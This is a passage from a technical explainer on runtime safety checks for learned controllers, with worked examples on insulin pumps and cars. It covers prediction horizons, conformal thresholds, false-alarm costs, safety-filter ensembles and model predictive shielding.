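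The time the fallback needs can vary a lot. After a large meal dose, suspending the pump does not remove the insulin already under the skin, so a 20-minute horizon would be far too short. In a car, braking time depends on speed. At a deceleration of 5 meters per second squared, stopping takes 2 seconds from 10 meters per second and 4 seconds from 20. A fixed horizon has to be long enough for the slowest recovery the system may need.

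### The longest useful horizon

The upper limit on how far ahead the check should look is the last step at which the interval's half-width is smaller than the margin of the best guess. Looking further ahead never helps with an "always" requirement, because each extra step can only lower the worst-case margin or leave it unchanged.

Suppose the predictor expects the patient's glucose to stay at 100 mg/dL, so the available margin $m$ is 30. Assume a one-step error $\varepsilon$ of at most 2 mg/dL and a growth factor $L$ of 1.1 per step. The compounding bound from the previous section gives an error of up to 27.2 mg/dL after nine steps and 31.9 after ten. The worst-case margin is +2.8 at step nine and −1.9 at step ten, so the upper limit is nine steps. In general, for $L > 1$, the margin lasts as long as

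$$K < \frac{\ln\left(1 + m(L-1)/\varepsilon\right)}{\ln L} .$$

For this patient, the horizon must be at least ten steps and at most nine, so no horizon works. The maximum horizon would be 14 steps at a steady 130 mg/dL and seven at 90, so the conflict is worst near the safety limit, where the check matters most. Halving the one-step error raises the maximum from nine steps to 14, but with $L$ above 1, each further halving adds only about seven steps at most. With calibrated intervals, an engineer can skip the formula and look up the step at which the measured half-width exceeds the margin.

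### When a direct predictor has the smaller error bound

A direct predictor takes the latest reading and the planned actions for the next $K$ steps and returns the state at step $K$. It never receives its own output, so it has no earlier prediction errors to amplify. Let $\delta_K$ be its largest error at step $K$. Li, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Myopic World Models*, show that its error bound is smaller than that of an iterated predictor if

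$$\delta_K < \varepsilon\,(1 + L + \dots + L^{K-1}) .$$

In the glucose example, the right side is 31.9 at step ten. A direct predictor with an error of up to 20 mg/dL at that step, ten times the one-step error, would leave a worst-case margin of +10. If $L$ were 0.9, the right side would be 13, and the direct predictor's error bound of 20 would be larger.

The condition compares two upper bounds, and an iterated predictor's actual error can be far below its bound when the errors from its steps partly cancel. The direct predictor's $\delta_K$ may also grow with $K$, because the combined effect of many actions is harder to learn than the effect of one. A designer should therefore compare both predictors' actual errors at step $K$ on held-out trajectories.

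Direct prediction usually needs a larger model. For a linear system with two state components and one action, a one-step model has six coefficients. Ten separate direct predictors, one for each of the next ten steps, have 240 in total if each takes all ten planned actions as input. Li and colleagues keep the model size fixed by using one network to compress any sequence of actions into a fixed-length list of numbers, so their model uses the same weights for every horizon.

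A predictor trained to predict ten steps ahead directly gets less information from the same recording than one trained to predict a single step. A thousand consecutive readings provide 999 one-step examples and 990 ten-step examples, but neighboring ten-step examples share nine of their ten steps.

Prediction is also harder when the learned controller chooses its later actions in response to later readings. An iterated predictor can run the controller on each predicted state, but a direct predictor produces no intermediate states to run it on. The engineer can instead assume a fixed plan of actions, or train the predictor on data collected with that controller and collect new data whenever the controller changes.

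A check on "always above 70" needs a prediction for every step, not only the last. The model by Li and colleagues can provide these if the program queries it once per step, although they note that the separate predictions are not guaranteed to form a consistent trajectory. This doesn't matter for this requirement, because the worst-case margin depends only on the range at each step.

### Full and partial observation

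In *Statistical Efficiency of Single- and Multi-step Models for Forecasting and Control*, Somalwar, Lee and colleagues (2026) mathematically compared three kinds of predictor for stable linear systems with random noise: iterated, direct, and a one-step model trained on the errors of its own rollout. All three use only the latest reading and the planned actions. The best choice depends on whether that reading includes the whole state.

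If it does, the ordinary one-step model is the most accurate when data is limited, followed by the one trained on rollouts and then the direct predictor. With enough data, all three reach the same accuracy, limited only by the noise. Until then, each has an excess error that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of readings. The one-step model has the smallest excess because it learns a single rule and reuses it at every step, and because its training targets contain only one step's noise.

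For a system with one component and no control inputs, their formulas are easy to evaluate. Suppose that each step preserves a share $a$ of any deviation from the usual level and adds noise with a variance of 1. The excess squared error at step $K$ is then

$$\frac{K^2 a^{2(K-1)}}{N} \ \text{(iterated)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=0}^{K-1}(2n+1)\,a^{2n} \ \text{(direct)}.$$

At step five with $a = 0.5$, these are $0.10/N$ and $2.2/N$, so the direct predictor's excess is about 23 times as large. With $a = 0.9$, they are $10.8/N$ and $14.3/N$, and the difference disappears as $a$ approaches 1. Even the factor of 23 matters little with plenty of data. With 1,000 readings, the direct predictor's excess is 0.002, while the noise contributes 1.33. The gap matters more for long horizons with control inputs, because the direct predictor has to learn the effect of every planned action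 separately.

If the reading is noisy or leaves out part of the state, the direct predictor becomes the more accurate one, and more data doesn't close the gap. Somalwar and colleagues give an example with two components, in which the sensor measures only the first, with some noise. The hidden second component pushes the first up or down and fades by 10% per step. From one reading to the next, the visible component seems to keep about 99% of its deviation, because the hidden one is still pushing it. An iterated predictor applies this 99% at every step, as if the push never faded, and predicts that 80% of the original deviation will remain after 20 steps. The best direct predictor for step 20 predicts 37%.

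A glucose sensor doesn't measure the insulin still active in the body or the food still in the gut, so a predictor that gets only the latest reading lacks information that affects future glucose. This favors direct prediction, but the analysis doesn't cover predictors that also use earlier readings. A program can estimate the active insulin from a pump's record of past doses, and an iterated predictor with that estimate may lose much less accuracy.

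Somalwar and colleagues found the same two orderings in simulations of one nonlinear system, at horizons of 5 to 25 steps. They also used the predictors to choose actions on a partly observed linear system. In one setting with a 20-step horizon, only the direct predictor led to a stable controller.

### Experiments at matched horizons

Li and colleagues trained their direct model on horizons of up to 100 steps, then tested it on simulated robots and compared it with MoSim, an iterated simulator with some physics built in. The table shows some of both models' mean squared errors at the final step, with the direct model first. The "skilled" motion came from a trained controller with some random actions mixed in.

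| Robot and motion | 1 step | 16 steps | 100 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, skilled | 0.19 / 0.28 | 0.29 / 1.82 | 0.45 / 11.0 | 1.38 / diverged |
| Humanoid, skilled | 0.28 / 0.69 | 1.90 / 9.25 | 5.78 / 17.5 | 7.78 / 20.4 |
| Cheetah, random | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.09 / 0.23 | 0.19 / 0.32 | 0.51 / 0.32 |
| Hopper, random | 0.37 / 0.01 | 0.41 / 0.19 | 0.41 / 0.42 | 0.60 / 0.60 |

The direct model has a much lower average error than MoSim in skilled motion. Its advantage is smaller in random motion, where MoSim is better in three of the eight comparisons. Average errors don't show how either model would affect a worst-case margin.

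Much of the advantage seems to come from training on long horizons. Li and colleagues trained another model, ADM, which processes actions one after another, on horizons of up to 100 steps instead of the usual three. On the humanoid, its normalized error at 100 steps fell from 0.78 to 0.30, close to the direct model's 0.27, but its error at one step rose from 0.14 to 0.34. A version of the direct model trained on up to 50 steps became inaccurate soon after step 50, so the training horizon should be at least as long as the check's.

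Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison of direct and iterated models in *Fast Inference-Time Policy Refinement via Action-Affine World Models*. They gave both the same data, similar numbers of parameters and training on the full eight-step horizon. They tested affine models, whose predictions are a constant plus a linear response to changes in the planned actions, and nonlinear models, which have no such restriction. The table gives the position error at step eight, averaged over four simulated manipulation tasks and scaled so that the direct affine model scores 1.

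| | Direct | Iterated |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | 1.00 | 1.83 |
| Nonlinear | 1.31 | 1.16 |

For affine models, Wang and colleagues prove that the best direct predictor is at least as accurate as the best iterated one, because unrolling an iterated affine model always gives a direct affine model. The proof covers the best possible fit, not what a program learns from limited data. For nonlinear models, the iterated version was slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that a flexible one-step model can also capture complicated long-term responses if it is trained on several steps at once.

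A chunk-wise predictor returns the next few states in one pass. Song and colleagues found that these predictors had lower errors than the rollout of a one-step model, but their errors still grew with the horizon. The controllers they trained with these predictors performed best at horizons of two and four steps and worse at five.

Chunks can also be a compromise, since a program can iterate them. Suppose a predictor covers five steps of the glucose example with an error of at most 6 mg/dL at the fifth. Running it twice reaches step ten, and the second run multiplies the error from the first by $1.1^5 = 1.61$. The error at step ten is then at most 6 + 1.61 × 6 = 15.7 mg/dL, about half the bound of 31.9 mg/dL for ten single steps.

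### How feedback narrows the set

The error bounds so far assume a fixed plan of actions. A controller that responds to new readings can reduce deviations from the plan, and a prediction that includes this response can be much narrower. Suppose a deviation grows by a factor of 1.1 per step without correction, and at each step the controller removes an amount equal to half of the current deviation. The factor becomes 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6, so the error bound levels off at $\varepsilon/(1 - 0.6) = 2.5\,\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the bound never exceeds 5 mg/dL, compared with 31.9 at step ten without feedback, so a margin of 30 would be enough for any horizon.

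Sensor errors reduce the benefit. If readings can be off by 5 mg/dL, the controller may add an error of 2.5 mg/dL at every step, and the ceiling rises to (2 + 2.5)/0.4, or about 11 mg/dL. Delay is a bigger problem for insulin. If each correction takes effect three steps late, which is the 15-minute action delay assumed above, the same controller makes deviations oscillate with growing size. A gentler correction avoids this but shrinks deviations more slowly or not at all. Insulin can also only lower glucose, so when glucose is too low, the pump can withhold insulin but can't correct any further.

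Tube-based prediction uses feedback systematically. The designer plans a central trajectory, adds a controller that steers the system back toward it, and computes how far the system can still stray at each step. The tube is the central trajectory plus these deviations. A program checks the tube by tightening every limit by the possible deviation and testing only the center. For example, if glucose must stay above 70 mg/dL and can stray by 5, the center must stay above 75.

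*Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (Li and Bastani, 2019) uses tubes to decide when to override a learned controller. The check predicts what would happen if the learned controller took one more action and the fallback then took over.

1. Compute the state that the learned controller's action should lead to.
2. Plan a path from there to a resting state, such as a robot standing still.
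3. Simulate the fallback many times as it follows this path under random disturbances.
4. At each time step, draw a box around the simulated deviations from the path.
5. Allow the action only if the path plus its boxes stays safe and ends in a region where a simple controller can hold the system.

The ranking argument for held-out errors also applies to these boxes. A new trajectory leaves the smallest box around the simulated ones only if it is the most extreme in some direction. Li and Bastani used 1,500 simulations, and a box for four state components has eight sides, so the probability is at most 8/1,501, or about 0.5%, per step. By the union bound, the probability of leaving at least one of eleven boxes is at most about 6%.

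Li and Bastani tested the method on a pole balanced on a cart and on two kinds of particle moving among obstacles. None of the 150 runs on each system was unsafe, but the true failure rate could still be about 2%. For the particle that steers like a car, the probability of reaching the goal dropped by about 20%. They assumed known dynamics and a known distribution of disturbances. To save time, they computed the boxes once, from a single starting state, and reused them everywhere, which invalidates the guarantee.

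*Glycemic Safety Tube* (2026) uses "tube" differently, to mean a fixed range within which an insulin controller must keep glucose. The controller relies only on feedback, with no patient model or prediction. It kept glucose in range throughout simulations in which the patients' parameters varied. In a more detailed simulator with a different structure, the share of time in range was well above clinical targets. Its guarantee requires a limit on how much meals can disturb glucose.

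### What re-running the check at every step repairs

The check makes a new prediction whenever a reading arrives, so it never relies on an old one for long. In the glucose example without feedback, a prediction made ten steps ahead may be off by 31.9 mg/dL. A prediction for the same moment may be off by only 12.2 mg/dL when made five steps ahead, and by 2 mg/dL when made one step ahead. Wang and colleagues use this in their controller, which plans corrections for eight steps, carries out only the first and then plans again.

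A new reading corrects the starting point of the prediction, but not a fault in the predictor. If the predictor ignores exercise, each new prediction for a patient who is out running will again be too high. Repeated checks also add up to more misses. With a check every 5 minutes, or 288 a day, and 95% joint coverage, the true trajectory will leave the predicted set in about 14 checks a day on average. Li and Bastani's guarantee likewise covers only the next step. They point out that it can't extend to an unlimited run, because a large enough disturbance may occur at any step.

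Frequent checks also can't make up for a horizon that is too short. Suppose glucose will drop below 70 at 8:00 unless the fallback acts. With the delays assumed above, the fallback must take over at least 35 minutes earlier, by 7:25. The reading available at 7:25 shows glucose at 7:15, so a check with a 25-minute horizon predicts only as far as 7:40 and passes the action. It doesn't predict the low until 7:45, which is 20 minutes too late. A check with a 50-minute horizon can first predict it at 7:20, in time for the fallback to take over. A shorter horizon is enough only if the check also requires the last predicted state to be one from which the fallback can keep the patient safe.

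## When should a negative worst-case margin trigger an override?

If both ends of a flowpipe's score range are positive, every predicted state is safe, and if both are negative, every predicted trajectory breaks the requirement. If the range straddles zero, such as from −6 to +22, the check can't rule out harm. A check that triggers an override whenever the worst-case margin is negative treats this undecided case like a definite violation.

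The main argument for this rule is that waiting until both ends of the interval are negative takes too long. Suppose the errors in a half-hour glucose prediction are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL. The 95% interval extends 19.6 mg/dL to either side of the prediction, so its upper end falls below 70 only when the prediction is below 50.4. By then the chance of a low is at least 97.5%, and the fallback controller probably no longer has enough time to act. A missed low can also do far more damage than a short interruption of insulin.

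The argument against the rule is that a negative worst-case margin shows only that a violation is possible. If the best guess for glucose is 88 and the interval runs from 68.4 to 107.6, the override fires even though the chance of a low is only 3.6%. About 96 of 100 such overrides are needless, and each carries its own risks. Withholding insulin raises glucose, and sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. A designer therefore has to decide how likely a violation must be to justify the risks of an override.

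### The interval level sets the firing threshold

Let $M$ be the true margin and $B$ a lower bound calibrated at level $\alpha$, so that $M$ falls below $B$ with probability $\alpha$. If $B$ is negative, every margin below $B$ is also below zero. If $B$ is zero or positive, every margin below zero is also below $B$. Therefore

$$B < 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P(M<0) \ge \alpha, \qquad B \ge 0 \;\Rightarrow\; P(M<0) \le \alpha .$$

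The sign of the bound shows whether the chance of a violation is above or below $\alpha$. For a two-sided interval that misses equally often on each side, $\alpha$ is half the total miss rate, so the lower end of a 90% interval has $\alpha = 0.05$.

The costs determine which $\alpha$ to use. Let $p$ be the chance of a violation, $c_v$ the cost of the harm and $c_o$ the cost of an override that prevents it. Without an override, the expected cost is $p\,c_v$. With one, it is $c_o$. The override is worthwhile if

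$$p > \frac{c_o}{c_v} .$$

If the harm is 50 times as bad as an override, the threshold for overriding is a 0.02 probability of harm. A check that triggers when the lower bound is negative applies this threshold if the bound has $\alpha = 0.02$, which is the lower end of a 96% two-sided interval. The table shows the effect of other ratios in the glucose example.

| Harm costs this many times as much as an override | $\alpha$ | Override fires when the best guess is below |
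|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 78.4 mg/dL |
| 20 | 0.05 | 86.4 mg/dL |
| 50 | 0.02 | 90.5 mg/dL |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 100.9 mg/dL |

The interval level therefore also sets the firing threshold. A designer who picks a 90% interval out of habit implicitly assumes that the harm is 20 times as bad as an override.

The derivation requires the bound to have the right miss rate in the current state, but conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over states. The guarantee of Lindemann and colleagues therefore means that at most a fraction $\delta$ of all checks pass an action and are followed by a violation. Among passed checks, the limit is $\delta$ divided by the fraction that pass. With $\delta = 0.02$, that is 2.1% if 95% of checks pass, but 5% if only 40% do. The guarantee also allows bounds that are too cautious, so a negative bound doesn't prove that the chance of a violation is at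 least $\delta$.

### What the cost formula assumes

The formula applies only if the override always prevents the harm. If it does so with probability $q$, the threshold rises to $c_o/(q\,c_v)$. With $c_o = 1$, $c_v = 50$ and $q = 0.5$, the override should fire only when the chance of a violation is above 4%. If nothing can prevent the harm any more, $q$ is zero and the override only adds its own cost.

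A second assumption is that every override is equally harmful. One five-minute pause in background insulin may hardly matter, but twelve in a row deprive the patient of an hour's worth. The harm from braking also varies, depending on how close the car behind is.

The formula also assumes that each check is the last chance to act. Suppose the chance of a low is 4%, but an override at the next check would still prevent three quarters of those lows. Waiting then carries a 1% chance of a harm of 50, which is an expected harm of 0.5. If the next check triggers an override in 10% of cases, that adds 0.1. The total of 0.6 is less than the harm of 1 from overriding now, so waiting is better, even though 4% is twice the threshold.

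Experiments with robots show how much these assumptions matter. *RESCUE* (2026) evaluates monitors for robots that run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions into movements. It scores the monitors on how well they predict failures and on the cost of the interventions they trigger. In the two main test conditions, where the robot's own controller was strong, no monitor had a demonstrably lower cost than never intervening. When the experimenters chose the alarm thresholds to minimize cost on validation data, five of eight combinations of monitor and intervention produced no alarms on the held-out data. The formula predicts this when failures are rare and interventions expensive, because the estimated chance of failure then seldom exceeds $c_o/c_v$. *RESCUE* does not treat the result as a general case against intervening.

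### How false alarms add up

A check that runs every 5 minutes runs 288 times a day. If it wrongly fires on 1% of the checks where no harm would follow, it causes about three needless overrides a day, one of them during an eight-hour night. Getting this down to one a week would require a rate of about 0.05%. A car that runs its check ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour, so a 1% rate would mean about 360 needless firings an hour.

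Such firings tend to cluster, because successive predictions share most of their errors. Three firings in a day may all come from one 15-minute episode. The firing rate also differs from $\alpha$. In the glucose example with $\alpha = 0.02$, the check fires every time the best guess is 88, so it triggers an override at every check for a patient whose best guess stays at 88 all night, and never for one whose best guess stays at 130.

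The check can be worth having even if most of its overrides are needless. Suppose an override would prevent a low at one check in 1,000, and the check triggers an override in 95% of these cases and 1% of the others. In 1,000 checks, or about three and a half days, it makes on average 0.95 useful overrides and 10 needless ones, so 9% of its overrides are useful. If each override does 1 unit of harm and each low it prevents would have done 50, the overrides do 10.9 units of harm in total and prevent 47.5. But if each override does 5 units of harm, the total is 54.7, and the patient would be better off without the check.

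Designers can use conformal prediction to limit either misses or false alarms:

- *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) limits misses. Its monitor compares a predicted flight state with past safe and unsafe states, and the engineer sets the alert threshold from a chosen miss rate. The pilot can also watch a p-value and abort the maneuver when it exceeds that rate.
- *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) limits false alarms. It calibrates a robot monitor on successful runs only, so that a new successful run triggers an alarm with probability at most $\alpha$.
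- *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) compares a threshold that balances the two kinds of error with a conformal one that keeps misses rare.

Limiting one kind of error does not limit the other, so a monitor with a low miss rate can still trigger many needless overrides, as the example of 1,000 checks shows. The $p$ in the cost formula is the chance of harm given the current prediction, not the miss rate, which is the share of unsafe cases that raise no alert. Some monitors adjust their threshold during operation to hold the false-alarm rate steady, but according to *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026), this also hides slow real changes.

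### Buffers

With a positive buffer, the override fires when the worst-case margin falls below, for instance, +5 instead of 0. The buffer can cover errors that the calibration data don't contain, such as sensor drift. It also causes more needless overrides because the check fires earlier.

A fixed buffer makes the override fire at different probabilities in different states. With a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL and $\alpha = 0.05$, a buffer of 5 mg/dL makes it fire when the chance of a low exceeds 1.6%. With a standard deviation of 4 mg/dL, the same buffer makes it fire when the chance exceeds 0.2%. A designer who wants the check to fire earlier, but at the same probability in every state, should lower $\alpha$ instead.

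### Several negative results in a row

The check can require two or three consecutive negative results before triggering an override. If 1% of checks gave needless negative results and these errors were independent, two in a row would occur about once every 35 days. In practice, the errors persist from one check to the next. If 60% of needless negative results are followed by another, such pairs occur about 1.7 times a day.

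Waiting for each additional result takes 5 minutes. A rule that requires three negative margins in a row therefore delays the override by 10 minutes, during which glucose falling at 2 mg/dL per minute drops by another 20 mg/dL. With the delays assumed in the previous section, the minimum horizon rises from 50 to 60 minutes, where the prediction intervals are wider. A designer can reduce this problem by letting strongly negative margins trigger the override at once.

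A monitor can also accumulate evidence instead of counting results. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) does this for a barrier certificate, a learned function meant to show that a system will stay within its safe states. Such a monitor usually keeps a score that starts at 1 and is multiplied by a factor at every step. The factor is chosen so that the score doesn't grow on average while the certificate is valid, and the probability that the score ever reaches $1/\alpha$ is then at most $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches 20. If the evidence against the certificate doubles the score at each step, the alarm comes after five steps, or 25 minutes for a pump that runs a check every 5 minutes.

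This guarantee covers the whole run, whereas a false-alarm rate of 1% applies to each check separately. The alarm threshold can also start higher or lower and still reach the same final value, which trades off unnecessary alarms against prompt detection. Evidence takes time to accumulate, so the method is better suited to detecting a certificate that has stopped being reliable than a low that is half an hour away.

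### Separate thresholds for firing and release

An override can remove the condition that triggered it. When the fallback suspends insulin, predicted glucose rises and the next proposed dose passes the check. The learned controller then resumes, glucose falls again, and the override is triggered again. Rapid switching like this can produce behavior that neither controller was designed for.

Hysteresis keeps the override from repeatedly switching on and off by using two thresholds. For instance, the override starts when the worst-case margin falls below 0 but ends only when the margin reaches +10. The release threshold doesn't delay the first override. Suppose six successive checks, 5 minutes apart, give margins of −1, +2, −2, +1, +3 and +12. A test of the sign alone overrides the controller twice, for 5 minutes each time. With hysteresis, one override lasts 25 minutes, so the patient goes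 another 15 minutes without insulin and glucose may end up too high.

### Grading the response

A check can also make a small correction for a slightly negative margin and a large one for a very negative margin, as Dong and colleagues do with background insulin. The cost formula shows when this helps. Suppose a full override costs 1 and always prevents a harm of 50, while a mild correction costs 0.2 and prevents the harm half the time. The expected costs are then

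$$50p \ \text{(no response)}, \qquad 0.2 + 25p \ \text{(mild)}, \qquad 1 \ \text{(full)}.$$

Doing nothing has the lowest expected loss when $p$ is below 0.8%, the mild correction from 0.8% to 3.2%, and the full override above that. If the only options were doing nothing and a full override, the switch would come at 2%. The mild correction therefore allows intervention at a lower $p$, and it does less harm than a full override when no intervention was needed. However, it may be too weak, and a full override may no longer work by the time the next check reveals this.

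*RESCUE* found that excess cost fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4 when the same alarms triggered a scripted recovery movement instead of an immediate stop and reset. Even so, in the two main test conditions, no monitor had a demonstrably lower cost than never intervening.

The size of the worst-case margin is a poor measure of how likely harm is. A 95% interval of 50 to 150 and one of 50 to 70 both have a worst-case margin of −20 against the lower limit of 70. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance of falling below 70 is 12% in the first case and 97.5% in the second. A response based only on the lower end of the interval would be the same in both cases. The designer can instead use both ends of the interval, or grade the response by probability. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes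 monitors that return the probability that a trajectory will meet its requirement.

### Calibrating the switch for an ensemble of safety filters

Many learned safety filters switch to their fallback when an estimated safety value drops below a small, hand-picked positive buffer. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, replace this buffer with a calibrated one. Each filter combines a learned fallback controller with a network that estimates roughly the lowest margin the system will reach if the fallback takes over. This estimate can be too high, so they calibrate it.

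1. Run the system with a filter that switches when the uncalibrated estimate is zero or less, and take one random state from each run. They collected 10,000 states.
2. Simulate the fallback from each state and record by how much the network overestimated the outcome. Underestimates count as zero.
3. Find the correction $\hat q$ that is at least as large as a share $1-\alpha$ of these overestimates.
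4. During operation, compute the next state under the ordinary controller, and fire if the estimate for that state minus $\hat q$ is zero or less.

Tabbara and colleagues trained five filters from different random starts and calibrated each separately. The ensemble overrides the ordinary controller only if all five corrected estimates are zero or less. The fallback with the highest corrected estimate then takes over.

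The test used a simulation where a car has to overtake one vehicle and avoid another coming toward it. The ordinary controller was hand-written and did nothing to avoid either vehicle. A violation was a collision or leaving the road. The table gives the results of 50 trials with $\alpha = 0.06$.

| | No filter | Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Filter 4 | Filter 5 | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
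| Violations | 46% | 8% | 22% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 4% |
| Correction $\hat q$ | – | 1.61 | 2.37 | 0.87 | 1.04 | 1.16 | – |

The ensemble had violations in 4% of trials when it chose the best fallback again at every step, and in 6% when it kept the same fallback until the ordinary controller looked safe again. Tabbara and colleagues say that the ensemble matched the best single filter, but they report two violations for the ensemble and one for Filter 3. With 50 trials, that difference means little. More usefully, the ensemble did well even though it included Filter 2, which had 11 violations.

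Lower values of $\alpha$ make the override fire earlier, but they did not steadily reduce violations. Tabbara and colleagues attribute this to the small number of trials and to the fallbacks' training data, which came from runs that switched only when danger was close. A more cautious threshold activates the fallback in calmer states that it has rarely encountered, where its actions may be unpredictable. Filter 2 had both the largest correction and the most violations. This contradicts the cost formula's assumption that an override always works, and it means that a designer can't make up for a weak fallback by triggering it earlier.

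Setting $\alpha$ to 0.06 doesn't guarantee that 94% of trips are safe, because the calibrated threshold changes which states the system visits. The ensemble rule weakens the guarantee further, because a single positive estimate among the five is enough to prevent an override. Each corrected estimate is too high at most 6% of the time, but by the union bound, at least one of the five could be too high as much as 30% of the time.

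Tabbara and colleagues therefore add a second stage that tests the finished system. If $k$ of $N$ new trials end in a violation, they model the probability of a safe trip with a beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. For two violations in 50 trials, the distribution has a mean of 94.1% and a standard deviation of 3.3 percentage points. For 20 in 500, the mean is 95.8% and the standard deviation is 0.9 points. The result applies to starting conditions like those in the trials, and an engineer who later changes the threshold has to run new trials.

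### What needless overrides cost on the road

Automatic emergency braking overrides a human driver when a collision seems imminent. It is one of the few automatic overrides in use on millions of vehicles, though it is not an interval check on a learned controller. Official investigations document what happens when it brakes for no reason.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an engineering analysis of Daimler's Freightliner and Western Star trucks (NHTSA, 2025). An engineering analysis is an advanced stage of a defect investigation. Drivers reported that the trucks braked with no apparent obstacle ahead. NHTSA had opened a similar analysis of the Honda CR-V and Accord in 2024. Carrier Management (2024), a trade publication, gives the number of vehicles and complaints in the Honda case. NHTSA (2025) also covers the Honda Insight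 and Passport.

| Vehicles | Estimated number | Reports or complaints | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daimler trucks | 250,000 | 347 | 24 |
| Honda CR-V and Accord | about 3 million | 2,876 | 47 |
| Honda Insight and Passport | 295,125 | 475 | 3 |

One of the truck reports involved a death. The CR-V and Accord cases included 93 incidents with injuries. These are reports of a possible defect, and NHTSA had not established that false braking caused each crash. Honda said that some customers may have misunderstood the system.

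We can't calculate the average harm of a needless override from these figures, because nobody knows how many false activations went unreported. About 7% of the truck reports involved a crash, but Daimler says that the vast majority of false activations are very short and slow the truck by about 5 miles per hour. Drivers probably report few of those. NHTSA also described cases in which the brakes stopped a truck completely in its lane. Needless overrides by the same system can therefore do very different amounts of harm, which a single value of $c_o$ doesn't reflect.

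Some needless braking is a minor problem. *Tesla Phantom Braking Investigation Closed by Feds* (2026) describes cars that slowed by 10 to 20 miles per hour on highways for no visible reason. Driver assistance such as adaptive cruise control caused the slowing, rather than emergency braking. No car left its lane or came to a complete stop. After software updates, incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026. NHTSA closed the investigation, citing the low hazard among its reasons.

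The choice of system also matters. NHTSA found a significantly lower rate of claims for the Daimler trucks that had emergency braking from another supplier, Wabco, although they were the same models from the same years. Other faults are unrelated to the firing threshold. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes trucks whose software was set up for a radar mounted farther to the left than it actually was, so vehicles in the next lane seemed to be in the way. Waiting for several detections in a row would probably not have helped, because the error shifted every reading in the same direction.

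A designer has to weigh false alarms against the crashes that braking prevents. In the November 2026 press release *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA's administrator credits automatic emergency braking with preventing "countless crashes." The agency nevertheless proposed giving manufacturers until 2031 instead of 2029 to meet a stricter standard, and asked for data on false activations and the risks of unexpected braking. A designer would need the same data to estimate $c_o$ for a car.

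## Can the fallback controller still keep the system safe when it takes over?

An override prevents harm only if the fallback controller takes over early enough. A check that tests only the next predicted state can't ensure this, because a state can be safe in itself and still lead to an accident that no controller can prevent.

### A safe next state can be too late

Suppose a car is traveling at 20 meters per second toward an obstacle 40 meters away. The check runs every 0.5 seconds, and the fallback brakes at 6 meters per second squared. If the learned controller holds its speed for one more step, the gap shrinks to 30 meters, which is too short even though it looks safe. A car with speed $v$ and deceleration $a$ needs a distance of $v^2/(2a)$ to stop, which is 400/12 = 33.3 meters here. Even with full braking from 30 meters, the car hits the obstacle at 6.3 meters per second.

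The useful margin is therefore the gap minus the stopping distance. Suppose also that the measured gap may be off by 2 meters and the speed by 1 meter per second. In the worst case, the gap is 38 meters and the speed 21 meters per second, so the car needs 36.75 meters to stop. The table gives the margin in meters.

| | Brake now | Wait one step, then brake |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | +6.7 | −3.3 |
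| Worst case | +1.25 | −9.25 |

The override has to trigger now. One step earlier, with a gap of 50 meters, waiting would still have left a worst-case margin of +0.75, so the check correctly passed the action. A check on the next gap alone would keep passing actions until the gap was 10 meters, and the car would hit the obstacle at almost 17 meters per second.

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that a system's limits allow from the smaller set of states that are actually safe. For example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer avoid a collision. A state is recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the system safe from then on, so recoverability depends on both the state and the fallback. If the fallback could brake at 8 meters per second squared, a car moving at 20 meters per second would stop within 25 meters, so a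 state with a 30-meter gap would be recoverable.

In insulin dosing, a patient can have a normal glucose reading and still be in a state the fallback can't recover from. In the earlier example, each unit of active insulin lowers glucose by another 40 mg/dL, so a patient at 120 mg/dL with 1.5 units still active will fall to 60 mg/dL if nobody intervenes. That is below the limit of 70 mg/dL, and a fallback that only suspends the pump can't prevent it because it can't remove the insulin already active.

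### The shielding rule and its proof

Model predictive shielding overrides a learned action if the fallback controller might not be able to recover from the state that follows. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) introduced the method for systems with known, deterministic dynamics, where one simulation of the fallback is enough to test a state. When predictions are uncertain, the shield should allow the learned action only if, from every state it may lead to, the fallback keeps the worst-case margin positive until the system reaches a state known to be safe indefinitely.

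The last condition matters because a ten-step simulation doesn't show whether the system stays safe after the tenth step. For a car, the final state can be a standstill in a safe place. An airplane can't stop in the air, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it can circle in a safe area, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. They add that the slightest disturbance can push a system out of such a state, so the designer should find a region around the state where a controller can keep the system.

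Such a region is harder to find when the system is a patient on an insulin pump. If the pump stays suspended, glucose eventually rises too high, so the fallback must resume a background dose that keeps glucose steady. Even then, a meal or exercise can change glucose, so whether the fallback can keep the patient safe indefinitely depends on which disturbances the designer has planned for.

The proof that the rule preserves safety is by induction. Assume for now that the uncertainty sets always contain the true state.

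1. The system starts in a recoverable state.
2. If the check passes the learned action, the next state is recoverable, because the check has just tested every state the action may lead to.
3. If the check rejects the action, the fallback acts. The current state is recoverable, so the fallback can bring the system safely to the final region. After its first action, the rest of that route is still available, so the next state is recoverable too.
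4. Every recoverable state is safe, so the system is safe at every step.

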